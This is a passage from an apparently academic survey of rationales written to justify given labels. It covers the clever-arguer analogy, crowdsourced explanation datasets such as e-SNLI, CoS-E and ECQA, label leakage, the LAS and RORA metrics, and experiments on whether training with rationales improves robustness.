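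The remaining safeguard is to test the rule on cases the author did not use. A worthless rule that fitted the first five cases has only a 3% chance of getting five fresh ones all right. The test works only if the analyst accepts the result. An analyst who responds to each failure by trying another rule from the list is using the fresh cases to choose the rule.

### When the conclusion comes first

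*The Bottom Line* (Yudkowsky, 2007) applies a related idea to arguments. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. Some signs suggest which one, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds, but none is certain. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B outbids the other. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs in favour of B and leaves out those in favour of A. A curious inquirer first lists the signs on both boxes, then writes the conclusion that there is an 85% probability that the diamond is in B.

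The inquirer's number depends on the signs, but the arguer's conclusion depends only on which owner bid more. The conclusion is therefore evidence of who paid, not of where the diamond is, whatever arguments the arguer writes above it.

Like the arguer, a hinted writer defends a conclusion it was given, but the conclusion comes from an answer key, which is usually right, instead of the highest bidder. *Against the Bottom Line* focuses on the quality of the process that produced the conclusion. For a training case, that process was the labelling. If the labelling was excellent, the conclusion deserves trust even if the reasons written for it are poor. On an unseen case, the student has no key, so its conclusion is only as good as its own method of choosing an answer. Practice in defending other people's conclusions may not have taught it a good method.

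Yudkowsky warns against using the story to dismiss any unwelcome argument. If a clever arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime. A label-conditioned rationale can also be sound. A commenter on the essay noted that a clever arguer cannot corrupt a machine-checkable proof. Column addition is similar because anyone can check each digit and carry, but an explanation of where Billy waited for his wife is much harder to check.

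### From single rationales to habits

A rationale usually explains why one answer is right in one case rather than stating a general rule, and calling it overfitted makes little sense if it implies nothing about other cases. But many rationales rely on a general claim. The train-station rationale relies on the claim that people wait at stations for arriving travellers. If the label had been "airport", the writer could have said that travellers from France usually fly. Both claims are reasonable, and the writer uses whichever one fits the label. A single case is also a very weak test of such a claim, since about half of the hundred worthless rules would pass it.

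The student sees thousands of these rationales and learns habits from them, such as which details to notice, which general claims to rely on and when to settle on an answer. It uses these habits on unseen cases as it would use a rule, so the argument about accommodation applies to them.

A student might learn to settle on an option and then look for something in its favour. This habit fits every label-conditioned rationale in the training data, and would fit just as well if all the labels were different. Karl Popper made the same complaint about Marx's theory of history and Freudian psychoanalysis, which he thought their followers could adjust to explain anything. The habit doesn't help the student choose an option on an unseen case. By contrast, the habit of adding up columns from the right fits the training data only if the recorded sums are correct. This philosophical argument explains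 why the first habit would be bad to learn, but only experiments can show whether students learn it.

Hiding the label from the writer reduces this freedom but may not remove it. An answer-blind writer has to choose an answer, which the keep-correct filter then checks. But if the writer guesses at random among five options and gets ten attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Keeping that attempt and discarding the rest is much like searching the list of rules. The number of attempts and what the writer could see therefore both affect which rationales are likely to reach the student.

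Training also differs from the philosophers' cases. A scientist who learns that a theory accommodates its evidence can trust it less, but a student trained as in STaR cannot discount rationales this way, because nothing in its training data shows which ones came from a hint. On the other hand, a habit has to suit many rationales at once to be worth learning, a constraint that no single rationale faces. Developers can also test the student on held-out questions. A high score is good evidence that its way of choosing answers works on similar cases, though not that its stated reasons are faithful.

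## Explanations people write for a label they were given

Two collections of human explanations, e-SNLI and CoS-E, appear often in research on models that explain their answers. In both, crowdworkers were given the label and wrote a rationale for it. The researchers who collected these rationales tried hard to get real reasons from the workers, with mixed success.

### Writing for e-SNLI and CoS-E

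The e-SNLI dataset adds explanations to SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two conflict and "neutral" otherwise. In one pair, the premise describes a man leaning over a pickup truck and the hypothesis is that a man is touching a truck. The label is entailment, and a worker explained that leaning over the truck implies touching it.

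In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues gave workers two sentences and their label, and asked them to highlight the words they considered essential for that label. Workers had to use at least half of the highlighted words in their explanation. They had to highlight at least one word of the premise for entailment and at least one word of each sentence for contradiction, but for a neutral pair they could highlight only words in the hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues believe these rules helped put workers in "the correct mindset". The rules also meant that the label influenced each explanation before the worker started writing it.

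Automatic checks blocked explanations of fewer than three words and copies of the premise or hypothesis, but some workers relied on templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". That template fits every neutral pair, so a worker who knows the label can fill it in without thinking about why the label is right. Camburu and colleagues listed the templates they had noticed, searched for explanations that differed from one by only a few characters, and had those explanations, 11% of the dataset, rewritten. In a sample of 1,000 explanations graded by hand, the final error rate was 9.6%. It was about twice as high for entailment, partly because workers often gave only one of the several reasons required.

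CoS-E contains explanations for questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Rajani and colleagues showed each worker the question, the options and the recorded answer, and asked, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" Workers highlighted words in the question and wrote at least four words of their own. Checks blocked explanations that only copied part of the question or an option. Rajani and colleagues later replaced explanations that called the answer the only correct or obvious option.

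A determined worker could still get past these checks. One CoS-E question is "What are you waiting alongside with when you're in a reception area?", and the recorded answer is "people". Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, quote its explanation, "People waiting alongside with when you're in a reception area", which is the question with the answer in place of the first three words. In the later version of CoS-E, which has five options per question instead of three, about 20% of the explanations belong to a small set of duplicates that have nothing to do with the question.

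In 2021, Aggarwal and colleagues published ECQA, a more careful set of explanations for the same questions. An ECQA explanation gives a reason for the recorded answer and reasons against the other options. For the reception-area question, the explanation is that nobody waits alongside a motel, hotel, chair or hospital, and that people in a reception area wait there together.

### Defending a label the annotator would not have chosen

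Neither the e-SNLI paper nor the CoS-E paper mentions a way for workers to object to a label. Some workers must have wanted one, because people often disagree with recorded labels. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried both tasks themselves in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* and matched the recorded label only 70% of the time for SNLI and 72% for CommonsenseQA.

An annotator who disagrees with a label can simply restate it. One CommonsenseQA question asks where a human can find clothes that aren't pants. The recorded answer is "dress shop", but the options also include "on planet earth", which is just as true. The CoS-E explanation, "dress shop can a human find clothes that aren't pants", gives no reason to prefer the dress shop, and it is hard to think of a good one.

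Other explanations support the label with a false claim. A reader asked where adults use glue sticks might well choose "classroom", but the recorded answer is "office". The ECQA explanation rejects the alternatives by claiming that "Adults don't go to classroom and school", although teachers do. In CoS-E, the recorded answer to a garbled question about which place is likely "to not just have a kosher restaurant" is New York City, presumably because New York has every other kind of restaurant too. The worker wrote that there is no kosher restaurant in New York, perhaps after reading "not just" as "not" and then looking for a claim that would make the label fit.

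These sentences do not prove that the annotators disagreed with the labels, since a careless annotator might have written the same things. Disagreement may also leave no sign, because an annotator can find a true and relevant reason for a label they would have rejected.

### When annotators choose the label themselves

In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) collected explanations from annotators who had chosen the labels themselves, whereas e-SNLI's annotators explained labels that somebody else had supplied. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe therefore claim that their dataset, LiveNLI, has ecological validity, meaning that the study's conditions resemble those in which the behaviour normally occurs.

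In one study, 48 native English speakers wrote 1,415 explanations for 122 sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset like SNLI with more varied text. Annotators decided whether the second sentence was most likely true, most likely false or could be either, given the first. They could choose more than one answer and had to explain each choice. They were instructed to avoid writing "Just because X doesn't mean Y" and to describe the circumstances in which X would not mean Y.

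In one pair, the premise is that the original wax models of some river gods are on display in a museum, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. The original MNLI annotators all chose neutral. In LiveNLI, neutral received 73% of the weight, entailment 23% and contradiction 4%. One annotator chose entailment because museums generally attract many people. Another thought that a museum could hardly stay open without thousands of visitors, so the hypothesis was probably true, unless this was a big museum with more interesting things to see. If either had been told to explain the label "neutral", they could have written, accurately, that the premise gives no visitor numbers, but that explanation would not have revealed what they really thought.

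Even annotators who agree on a label may have different reasons for it. In another pair, the speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe found such differences in about 13% of pairs.

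LiveNLI is an imperfect record of why its annotators chose their labels. They explained their choices afterwards, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did, so they too could sincerely misreport their reasons. A few also misread the sentences.

Letting annotators choose a label also lets them correct a wrong one, which they cannot do if they must explain a fixed label. SNLI-VE replaces each SNLI premise with the photograph it originally described. Photographs show more than their captions mention, so about 31% of the neutral labels became wrong. In *e-SNLI-VE*, Do, Camburu and colleagues (2020) asked workers to choose new labels for the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets, highlight the words that led to their decision and explain it. Only about 62% of the pairs stayed neutral, and a hand check put the new error rate at 12%. Do and colleagues think that having to justify their choices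 in writing probably made workers choose more carefully.

For all other pairs, Do and colleagues kept the old e-SNLI explanations. In a sample with correct labels, only 57% of the old explanations were relevant to the picture, while the new ones had a relevance score of 83.5%. But the people who wrote the new explanations could also see the picture, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the choice of label.

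Comparisons between e-SNLI and LiveNLI have a similar weakness, because their annotators read different sentences under different instructions. None of these studies randomly assigned annotators to see or not see the label. An experiment that did so would give both groups the same cases and instructions, then compare the reasons they wrote. It would have to include annotators who, without seeing the label, chose a different one. Leaving them out would make the groups less comparable, because the other group would still include people defending a label they reject. The existing datasets therefore make premise 1 of the argument plausible for human writers, but they don't measure how much the label changes what people write.

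### Leakage and legitimate support

Label leakage is information in a rationale that identifies the label without giving a reason for it. The reception-area explanation leaks the label by naming the answer. Wording can also leak it, as in the e-SNLI explanation "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." A reader could guess from "does not imply" alone that the pair is neutral. In ECQA, the order of sentences also leaks the label, because every explanation begins with the correct option.

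A good reason should also make the answer predictable. One CommonsenseQA question asks what would not be true of a basketball that had a hole but kept its general shape. The explanation is that air cannot stay in an object with a hole. A reader with the question and this explanation will easily choose "full of air" and know why. Predictability is suspicious only when the reader could name the answer without learning anything that supports it.

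Researchers usually test for leakage by asking a person or a model to name the label from the explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it was right for 96.83% of SNLI's test pairs. They had asked workers for self-contained explanations, which probably made the task easier. An explanation that depends on its case reveals less about the label. For example, "A woman is a person" explains equally well why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park".

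The test cannot separate leakage from support when the same sentence both reveals the answer and supports it. For example, one question is in which Spanish-speaking North American country you can get a great cup of coffee, and the CoS-E explanation is that Mexico is one of the largest coffee producers. This reveals the answer but also supplies a relevant fact. Hase et al. and Sun et al. therefore both deny that leakage makes an explanation bad for a human reader.

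When explanations leak the answer, it is hard to judge what a model gains from them. Rajani and colleagues gave the language model BERT the human explanations during both training and testing, and its accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 63.8% to 89.8%. It still scored 84.5% with the question removed. They called the setting unfair because the people who wrote the explanations had known the answers.

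Human ratings of explanations do not solve the problem. Hase and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate explanations and found that the best predictor of a high rating was whether a model could guess the answer from the explanation alone.

### How much of CoS-E and ECQA is useful

Sun and colleagues sorted all 1,221 explanations in the development set of the later CoS-E version by whether they leak the answer and whether they add background knowledge that would help someone answer the question.

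| | Adds background knowledge | Adds none |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the answer | 82 (6.7%) | 547 (44.8%) |
| Does not leak it | 59 (4.8%) | 533 (43.7%) |

About half of the explanations leak the answer, and fewer than one in eight add any knowledge. Those in the largest group leak the answer without adding knowledge, such as "discount shop retail shop" for why a cheap book would be found in a discount store. Those in the next largest group neither leak the answer nor add knowledge, such as "This word is most relevant" for why a person would want a large house.

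One researcher did most of this sorting, and three others checked a sample of 100. Crowdworkers were more generous when they compared CoS-E with ECQA on 120 questions.

| Crowdworkers' judgement | CoS-E | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background knowledge | 30.0% | 85.8% |
| Leaks the answer | 43.3% | 83.3% |

ECQA leaks almost twice as often as CoS-E but is still far more informative, so a measure that only penalised leakage would wrongly rank CoS-E above ECQA. The workers did not agree closely, but an indirect test gave a similar result. Sun and colleagues wrote deliberately empty explanations by turning each question and its answer into a statement. They then asked workers which explanation they would give to someone who lacked the background knowledge to understand the answer. Workers chose the real ECQA explanation 73% of the time and the empty one 9%. For CoS-E, they rejected both in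 92% of cases.

Sun and colleagues used QuaRTz, a dataset of questions about how one quantity affects another, to test whether a model can use an explanation that doesn't leak the answer. One question is whether a box of feathers would be lighter or heavier than a box of bricks. It comes with the statement that a given volume of a denser substance weighs more than the same volume of a less dense one. Swapping the feathers and the bricks would reverse the answer, but the statement would still be the right reason. The statement therefore can't reveal the answer by itself, and the reader has to apply it to the case.

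The language model T5 answered 70.9% of QuaRTz questions correctly when it was trained and tested without the statements. With a statement for every question in both training and testing, it answered 81.5% correctly, so a rationale can evidently help a model without leaking the answer.

Training with fewer statements did not clearly help. When only 5% of the training questions came with statements, T5 scored 67.9% with statements at test time, which is below the model that never used any. Sun and colleagues count this as an improvement because they compare it with the 38.3% scored by a model that was trained without statements but given them in the test. The input format was new to that model, so much of the apparent gain may come from getting used to the format. The same problem affects their headline result for CoS-E, a relative improvement of 47% on the 59 explanations that add knowledge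 without leaking the answer.

The model trained with a statement for every question scored 64.7% when the test had no statements, about six points worse than the model trained without any. This is a simple case of a model depending on text that it will not have in use, though this model only read the rationales and did not write them.

Training on ECQA had a different side effect, in that T5 apparently learned to look for the answer in the first sentence of the explanation. After training with 5% of ECQA's explanations in their original sentence order, T5 scored 93.9% on test questions that came with explanations in the same order. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the test explanations, the score fell to 76.7%, even though the shuffled text contained the same reasons.

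### Simulatability and LAS

Sorting explanations by hand is slow, so researchers have also designed automatic measures. Hase and colleagues start from simulatability, the degree to which an observer can predict a model's output. A helpful explanation should make the prediction easier. If *x* is the case, *e* the explanation and *y* the model's answer, the raw gain from explanations is

gain = Acc(*y* | *x*, *e*) − Acc(*y* | *x*),

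where Acc is the observer's accuracy given the items after the bar. For human explanations, *y* is the label the person was explaining. The observer, or simulator, can be a person, but Hase and colleagues usually used a T5 model. During its training they randomly hid either the case or the explanation, so that it learned to work from each alone.

An explanation can produce a large gain just by restating the answer. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) deals with this problem in three steps.

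1. Show the simulator only the explanation. If it names the right answer, count the item as leaking.
2. Calculate the gain separately for the leaking items (LAS₁) and the non-leaking ones (LAS₀).
3. Take the plain average, LAS = ½(LAS₀ + LAS₁), however many items each group contains.

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 0.30, while the other 20 raise it by 0.02. The raw gain is

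0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.244,

and LAS is

½(0.30 + 0.02) = 0.16.

If only 20 explanations leaked and the two gains stayed the same, the raw gain would drop to 0.076 but LAS would still be 0.16. LAS therefore corrects for how often explanations leak, but not for the effect of leakage within the leaking group. Even if that group's gain of 0.30 came entirely from restated answers, it would still have half the weight in the score.

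By this measure, human explanations raised the simulator's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points for CoS-E and 4.3 for e-SNLI. Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the CoS-E explanations and about 97% of the e-SNLI explanations leaked the label. At that rate, fewer than 300 of the 9,824 SNLI test pairs determine half of the e-SNLI score, which may be one reason the score is unstable. Two repeats with different random seeds gave 1.7 and 5.3, and a different simulator model gave −1.1. When Hase and colleagues took the simulator's place, their scores for individual items correlated only moderately (0.29) with the model's.

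If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined. This can easily happen with yes-or-no questions, where adding "The answer is True" or "The answer is False" to each explanation makes them all leak.

LAS also gives higher scores to explanations written to fit an answer. Hase and colleagues trained models to explain a case either with or without an answer to justify. The models that had an answer scored higher on both datasets (10.3 versus 3.8 on CommonsenseQA in one design), although the models' accuracy at choosing answers did not differ significantly. The higher scores are appropriate if LAS is used to measure how well an explanation justifies an answer, but they do not show that the explanations would help anyone choose better answers.

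### RORA

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove the part of an explanation that leaks the answer and measure what is left. One of its test questions is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people and people can ride horses. If someone added "The answer is True" to this explanation, RORA would try to remove the effect of that sentence and measure what the rest contributes.

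1. Train a small, simple model to predict the label from explanations alone, and find the words it relies on most. A model this simple can hardly follow the reasoning about horses, so it will rely on shortcuts such as the word "True".
2. Make a copy of the explanation for each possible label, and let another model rewrite the suspicious words to suit that label. One copy may now end in "The answer is False", but the recorded label attached to it stays the same.
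3. Train an evaluator on all the copies, with a penalty for relying on anything that doesn't work equally well across them. The last word is now useless as a clue, while the facts about horses are the same in every copy.
4. Compare the evaluator with a model that sees only the question.

The score is the average, over the test cases, of

log *p*(label | case, explanation) − log *p*(label | case),

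where the first probability comes from the evaluator and the second from the question-only model. A score of zero means that the explanation adds nothing usable once the leaks are discounted.

On these true-or-false questions, human explanations scored 0.115, equivalent to raising the probability of the right answer by about 12%. Adding the giveaway sentence raised the score only to 0.119, and the giveaway sentence alone scored 0.038. When Jiang, Lu and colleagues left out the steps that deal with leakage, the giveaway sentence alone scored 0.673, close to the 0.693 (log 2) gained by going from even odds to certainty.

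They also compared RORA with LAS on CommonsenseQA.

| Explanation | RORA | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA, as written | 1.30 | 0.365 |
| ECQA plus a sentence giving the answer | 1.33 | 0.373 |
| CoS-E, as written | 0.398 | 0.198 |
| Question and answer joined into a statement | 0.325 | 0.425 |
| Only a sentence giving the answer | 0.025 | 0.506 |

LAS ranks the two uninformative kinds of explanation above ECQA, even though the non-leaking group had members here. RORA ranks ECQA far above both, and CoS-E only slightly above the joined statements, which is consistent with what the crowdworkers told Sun and colleagues.

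Researchers using RORA have to decide how suspicious a word must be before they rewrite it and how strong to make the penalty. The rankings held over a fairly wide range of settings, but a very strong penalty made the evaluator ignore useful information as well, and the scores fell towards zero. For individual explanations, the correlation with human judgements was 0.36, well above an earlier measure's 0.05 but still modest.

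Some leaks also can't be separated from the reasons. In the coffee explanation, the word "Mexico" both gives the answer away and is the subject of the fact that supports it. The first step could also miss a leak that lies in the order of the sentences, as in ECQA, because it looks for suspicious words.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that RORA measures how informative an explanation is, not whether it is true. The false claim that adults don't go to school could raise the glue-stick explanation's score, because it would help an evaluator rule out "classroom" and settle on "office".

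## Unseen cases after training on human explanations

If human rationales contain useful reasons, a model trained to write them should depend less on accidental patterns in its training data and so do better on cases unlike that data. Researchers have tested this mainly on self-rationalising models, which output a rationale along with each label.

The accidental patterns, called spurious correlations, predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with why it is right. In SNLI, for example, a hypothesis containing the word "sleeping" is unusually likely to contradict its premise. A worker asked for a false statement about a photograph of people playing football could simply write that they were asleep. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping" will do well on similar pairs, but it will fail if the premise describes a sleeping dog and the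 hypothesis is that an animal is sleeping.

Most of these studies compare training on rationales with training on labels alone. None also trained models on rationales written for the same cases by annotators who had not seen the label, so the results do not isolate the effect of seeing it.

### Gains with little data, losses with more

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained six models from the BART, T5 and GPT-2 families. The models had 140 to 774 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. They trained one version of each model to output only a label and another to output a label followed by a rationale, using human-written rationales as training targets. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 SNLI pairs with e-SNLI rationales, and from 1,000 to 7,598 CommonsenseQA questions with ECQA rationales.

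One of their tests used 333 SNLI pairs in which words associated with a label during training point to the wrong answer. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy from adding rationales. A dash means no clear change.

| Model | 1,000 training pairs | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | +1.4 | −4.5 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| BART-large | +2.0 | – | – | – |
| T5-base | – | −2.0 | −2.6 | −1.7 |
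| T5-large | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-2 medium | +3.6 | +1.3 | −1.4 | – |
| GPT-2 large | +3.6 | – | −2.0 | – |

Rationales helped four of the six models when there were only 1,000 pairs, and clear losses occurred only with more data. BART-large and T5-large did not have the losses seen in their smaller versions.

The pattern was different on HANS, a set of artificial sentence pairs that tests whether models wrongly assume a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. For example, "If the psychologists ran, the programmers existed" contains every word of "the psychologists ran" but does not imply it. GPT-2 large gained 2 to 3.5 points on HANS at every training size. T5-base had the largest loss, 4.6 points, when trained on the fewest examples.

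Nearly all the changes on hard CommonsenseQA questions were within the margin of error. Ross and colleagues suggest that rationales may matter more when there are more spurious correlations to avoid. They found 3,496 words or other features statistically associated with a label in SNLI, but only 43 in CommonsenseQA.

They also checked whether any extra text would have had the same effect. With 1,000 SNLI pairs, correct rationales raised BART-large's accuracy on the hard pairs by 2.0 points, while mismatched rationales lowered it by 2.5 points. Results were similar when models only read the rationales in their prompts. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) found that swapping rationales between worked examples usually reduced accuracy, though sometimes only modestly. Rationales from an unrelated task reduced it on every dataset, but the models still answered some questions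 correctly.

The kind of reason mattered too. With 1,000 questions, ECQA's reasons for the right option raised BART-large's test accuracy by 2.2 points, its reasons against the other options lowered it by 4.1, and a paragraph combining both lowered it by 2.3. Cutting all the texts to the same maximum length did not remove the losses. These losses are surprising if rationales teach a model how to decide, because ruling out the alternatives is a large part of answering a five-option question. Ross and colleagues tentatively suggest that reasons for the right option help more because they are closer in topic to the answer the model has to give.

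Considering alternative labels can still help without fine-tuning. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) had models explore explanations for every possible label, which improved performance on out-of-distribution data compared with prompts that explained only the correct labels.

### A larger gain on the same test

A later study, *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?* (Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues, 2023), reports much bigger benefits. The researchers fine-tuned models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters to write outputs such as "No it is neutral because the person is not necessarily training his horse." They trained on a third of e-SNLI and a third of ANLI, a dataset for which people deliberately wrote examples that existing models got wrong.

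A T5 model with three billion parameters improved from 74.9% to 81.8%, from 58.9% to 72.5%, and from 57.9% to 74.8% on the three parts of ANLI. ANLI was also in the training data, so these were not out-of-distribution tests. But the model also improved from 79.3% to 88.3% on SNLI pairs that people had edited to change the label, which were not in its training data.

Both studies used the SNLI pairs that a classifier could not label correctly from the hypothesis alone as a test. Ross and colleagues' T5-large scored 83.1% after training on 100,000 labels, and adding rationales made no clear difference. For Kavumba and colleagues, adding rationales raised T5-large's score from 82.1% to 88.7%.

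The amount of data cannot explain this, because Kavumba and colleagues used more data and still saw a gain. The order of output cannot explain it either, because both groups put the label first. Kavumba and colleagues added ANLI to the training data and had the model write "yes" or "no" before the exact label. The yes-or-no step added about one point in a separate test. Ross and colleagues trained their self-rationalising models on a mixture of examples with and without rationales. Neither study shows which of the remaining differences was responsible.

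The studies agree more on HANS, where the effect of training with rationales depends on the model family. On two of its three parts, this training lowered the accuracy of Kavumba and colleagues' largest T5 model from 46.3% to 30.3% and from 38.6% to 17.1%, but raised BART-large's from 27.3% to 63.7% and from 22.4% to 63.8%. Ross and colleagues' T5 models had also lost accuracy on HANS. They speculate that T5's pretraining may be the reason.

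Kavumba and colleagues argue that having to write a rationale makes a model rely less on superficial cues, their name for single words that give the label away. Their best evidence comes from a version of the task that leaves out the premise, so it can't be solved properly. A model trained on labels alone scored 63.7%, so it must have used cues in the hypothesis. A model trained with rationales scored 33.1%, no better than guessing among three labels. This makes sense because a rationale usually has to mention the premise. The result does not prove that the model ignores the cues when the premise is included.

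Their other checks are less convincing. When they replaced the rationales with random words, accuracy fell to zero, and they concluded that related explanations matter. But guessing would have scored about 33%, so the models had probably stopped producing recognisable labels. They also calculated that the association between "frowning" and "contradiction" almost disappeared once the training outputs included rationales, but this describes the training text and not the model's behaviour. Adding a rationale does not change how often "frowning" appears in a pair labelled "contradiction", so the drop probably comes from counting the extra words.

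### Before or after the label

When a model writes the label before the rationale, the rationale can influence the label only through training. If the rationale comes first, the label can depend directly on it, including any mistakes it contains.

Zhou and Tan tested the second arrangement in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021). They wrote explanations for the 118 templates behind HANS and called the result E-HANS. For the premise "the psychologist by the programmers saw the essayist" and the hypothesis "the psychologist saw the essayist", the explanation is that the psychologist by the programmers is still the psychologist. One BERT-based model learned to write such explanations, and another used the sentence pair and the generated explanation to choose a label.

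They trained on about 94 templates at a time, with one to 16 examples of each, or about 1,500 examples at most. The test pairs used familiar or new templates, and familiar or new words. In all four combinations, the system did worse than a classifier trained without explanations. First training both models on e-SNLI improved their results on unfamiliar pairs, but they still did worse than a label-only classifier that was also trained on e-SNLI first.

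Accuracy rose sharply when Zhou and Tan supplied the correct explanations at test time. This was partly due to label leakage, since the phrase "we do not know" occurs only in explanations for pairs without entailment. The model that generated the explanations often omitted the phrase where it belonged, especially for new words and templates.

On pairs with unfamiliar words, 99% of the explanations from the model without e-SNLI training also mentioned people or places that were not in the pair. For example, given a sentence about chaplains near a singer, it wrote about psychologists in front of a musician. The researchers who wrote the original explanations knew both the templates and the labels, but on a new pair the classifier had only the generator's imitation of those explanations.

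*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) directly compares training three small student models on chains of thought placed before the label and after it. Some students received the same chains with the words scrambled. The table averages the three students' accuracy on three datasets.

| Training text | Before the label | After the label |
|---|---|---|
| Original chain of thought | 69.9% | 73.2% |
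| Same words, scrambled | 32.7% | 72.0% |

Putting the original chain after the label gave better results than putting it before in all nine combinations of student and dataset. Scrambling the chain hurt results severely when it came before the label, but hardly at all when it came after. A student that puts its rationale after the label seems to gain little from the order of the reasoning, though it may gain from the words. This fits Ross and colleagues' finding that rationales for the wrong cases were harmful, since those rationales also contained the wrong words.

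The order of answer and rationale also helps explain why small training sets led to gains in Ross and colleagues' experiments but losses on E-HANS. With about 1,000 examples, a model may learn something from rationales without being able to write reliable ones, but unreliable rationales matter much less if it answers first. The comparison is imperfect because Zhou and Tan also used different models and artificial sentences.

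### Nineteen unfamiliar datasets

The widest test of self-rationalising models is *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* by Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned T5-Large and OLMo-7B on either e-SNLI, which has human-written rationales, or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with rationales written by GPT-3. They then tested the models on 19 other datasets, which covered sentence pairs like SNLI's, fact-checking, and the detection of false statements in machine-written summaries.

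Models trained on 128 examples per label often did about as well on the new datasets as models trained on the full training set, and sometimes better. The choice of training dataset mattered more than the number of examples. With 128 examples per label, OLMo reached an average F1 score of 63.2 after training on e-FEVER and 55.7 after training on e-SNLI. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and is out of 100 here.) The e-SNLI model had done much better on its own kind of data, so high scores on familiar cases did not reliably predict high scores on unfamiliar ones.

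This does not show that GPT-3's rationales are better than human ones, because the two datasets also differ in their sentences, labels and length. Yang and colleagues trained no label-only versions for comparison, so their results show how self-rationalising models differ from one another, but not whether writing rationales helped any of them.

Crowdworkers also rated rationales from 13 models, but only for cases the models had labelled correctly. Most models averaged between about 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1. The exception was OLMo trained on all of e-SNLI, which averaged 0.41. When asked to explain why a premise about Guns N' Roses supports the claim that they are an American hard rock band, it wrote "Guns is hard to form a hard hard hard hard."

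The ratings for individual rationales were noisy. For one case, three models gave the same stock sentence, that the context lacked the relevant information, and received scores of 0.22, 0.78 and 0.89.

Yang and colleagues also used an automatic measure of explanation quality and found that models with more accurate labels tended to write better rationales. Some of this correlation is built into the measure, which scores each rationale against the correct label, so a rationale that faithfully supports a model's wrong answer will usually score badly.

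### Random words as a control

Rationales might also help simply by making it harder for a model to memorise its training data, an effect called regularisation. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) describes the benefits of explanations in these terms. In that study, models fine-tuned with explanations judged the naturalness of text better than models fine-tuned only on labels, on almost every combination of training and test dataset.

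In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with highlights, the words that annotators mark as reasons for a label. BERT gives each input word an attention weight, which affects how much the word contributes to later processing. The researchers trained BERT and a related model, DeBERTa, to minimise

L = L(label) + λ L(attention),

where the first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises attention that differs from the highlights, and λ sets the balance between them. As a control, they replaced the highlights with an equal number of randomly chosen words, avoiding the highlighted ones where possible.

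The random words often worked as well as the human highlights. With 500 film reviews for training and one version of the attention penalty, BERT's F1 score on Yelp business reviews rose from 0.53 to 0.78 with human highlights and 0.77 with random words. When trained on all 1,472 film reviews, it scored 0.79 without any highlights. Herrewijnen and colleagues think the attention penalty mostly adds noise that prevents overfitting. When they trained models on deliberately scrambled labels, those without the penalty began to memorise the labels, while those with human or random highlights did not.

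Human highlights did have an advantage when the data contained a strong spurious correlation. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and changed the punctuation in 75% of them, so that positive reviews had exclamation marks and negative ones had question marks. On ordinary reviews, BERT then scored 0.55 without highlights, 0.57 with random ones and 0.83 with human ones, using another version of the penalty. But when the punctuation pointed to the wrong label, even the model trained on human highlights scored 0.01. The highlights had helped it use the rest of the review, but it still followed the punctuation when the two conflicted.

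These highlights also differ from the e-SNLI rationales because the film-review annotators were justifying their own decisions. The experiment does not compare them with highlights for a label somebody else had chosen, and it covers marked words rather than written explanations. Ross and colleagues tested written explanations and found that mismatched rationales did harm, so noise alone cannot explain the gains they reported.

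### What human readers learn

A rationale can also be tested on people. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to answer a question, read a model's rationale and answer again. The rationales came from GPT-3 and two T5 models, which had learned from examples with rationales. Five people answered each question, and the study used the majority answer.

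A rationale counted as useful if it turned a reader's wrong answer into a right one, and as not useful if the reader's answer was wrong after reading it. If the answer was right both before and after, there was no way to tell whether the rationale had helped.

| Questions | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes or no, needing several facts) | 17.8% | 35.0% | 47.2% |
| OBQA (multiple-choice science) | 15.3% | 54.9% | 29.9% |

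The "not useful" group includes questions that people got wrong both before and after seeing the rationale, so these figures do not show how many readers were misled. Rationales in the "useful" group could also contain errors. One helped readers see that Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, but wrongly dated the movement to the late 1600s.

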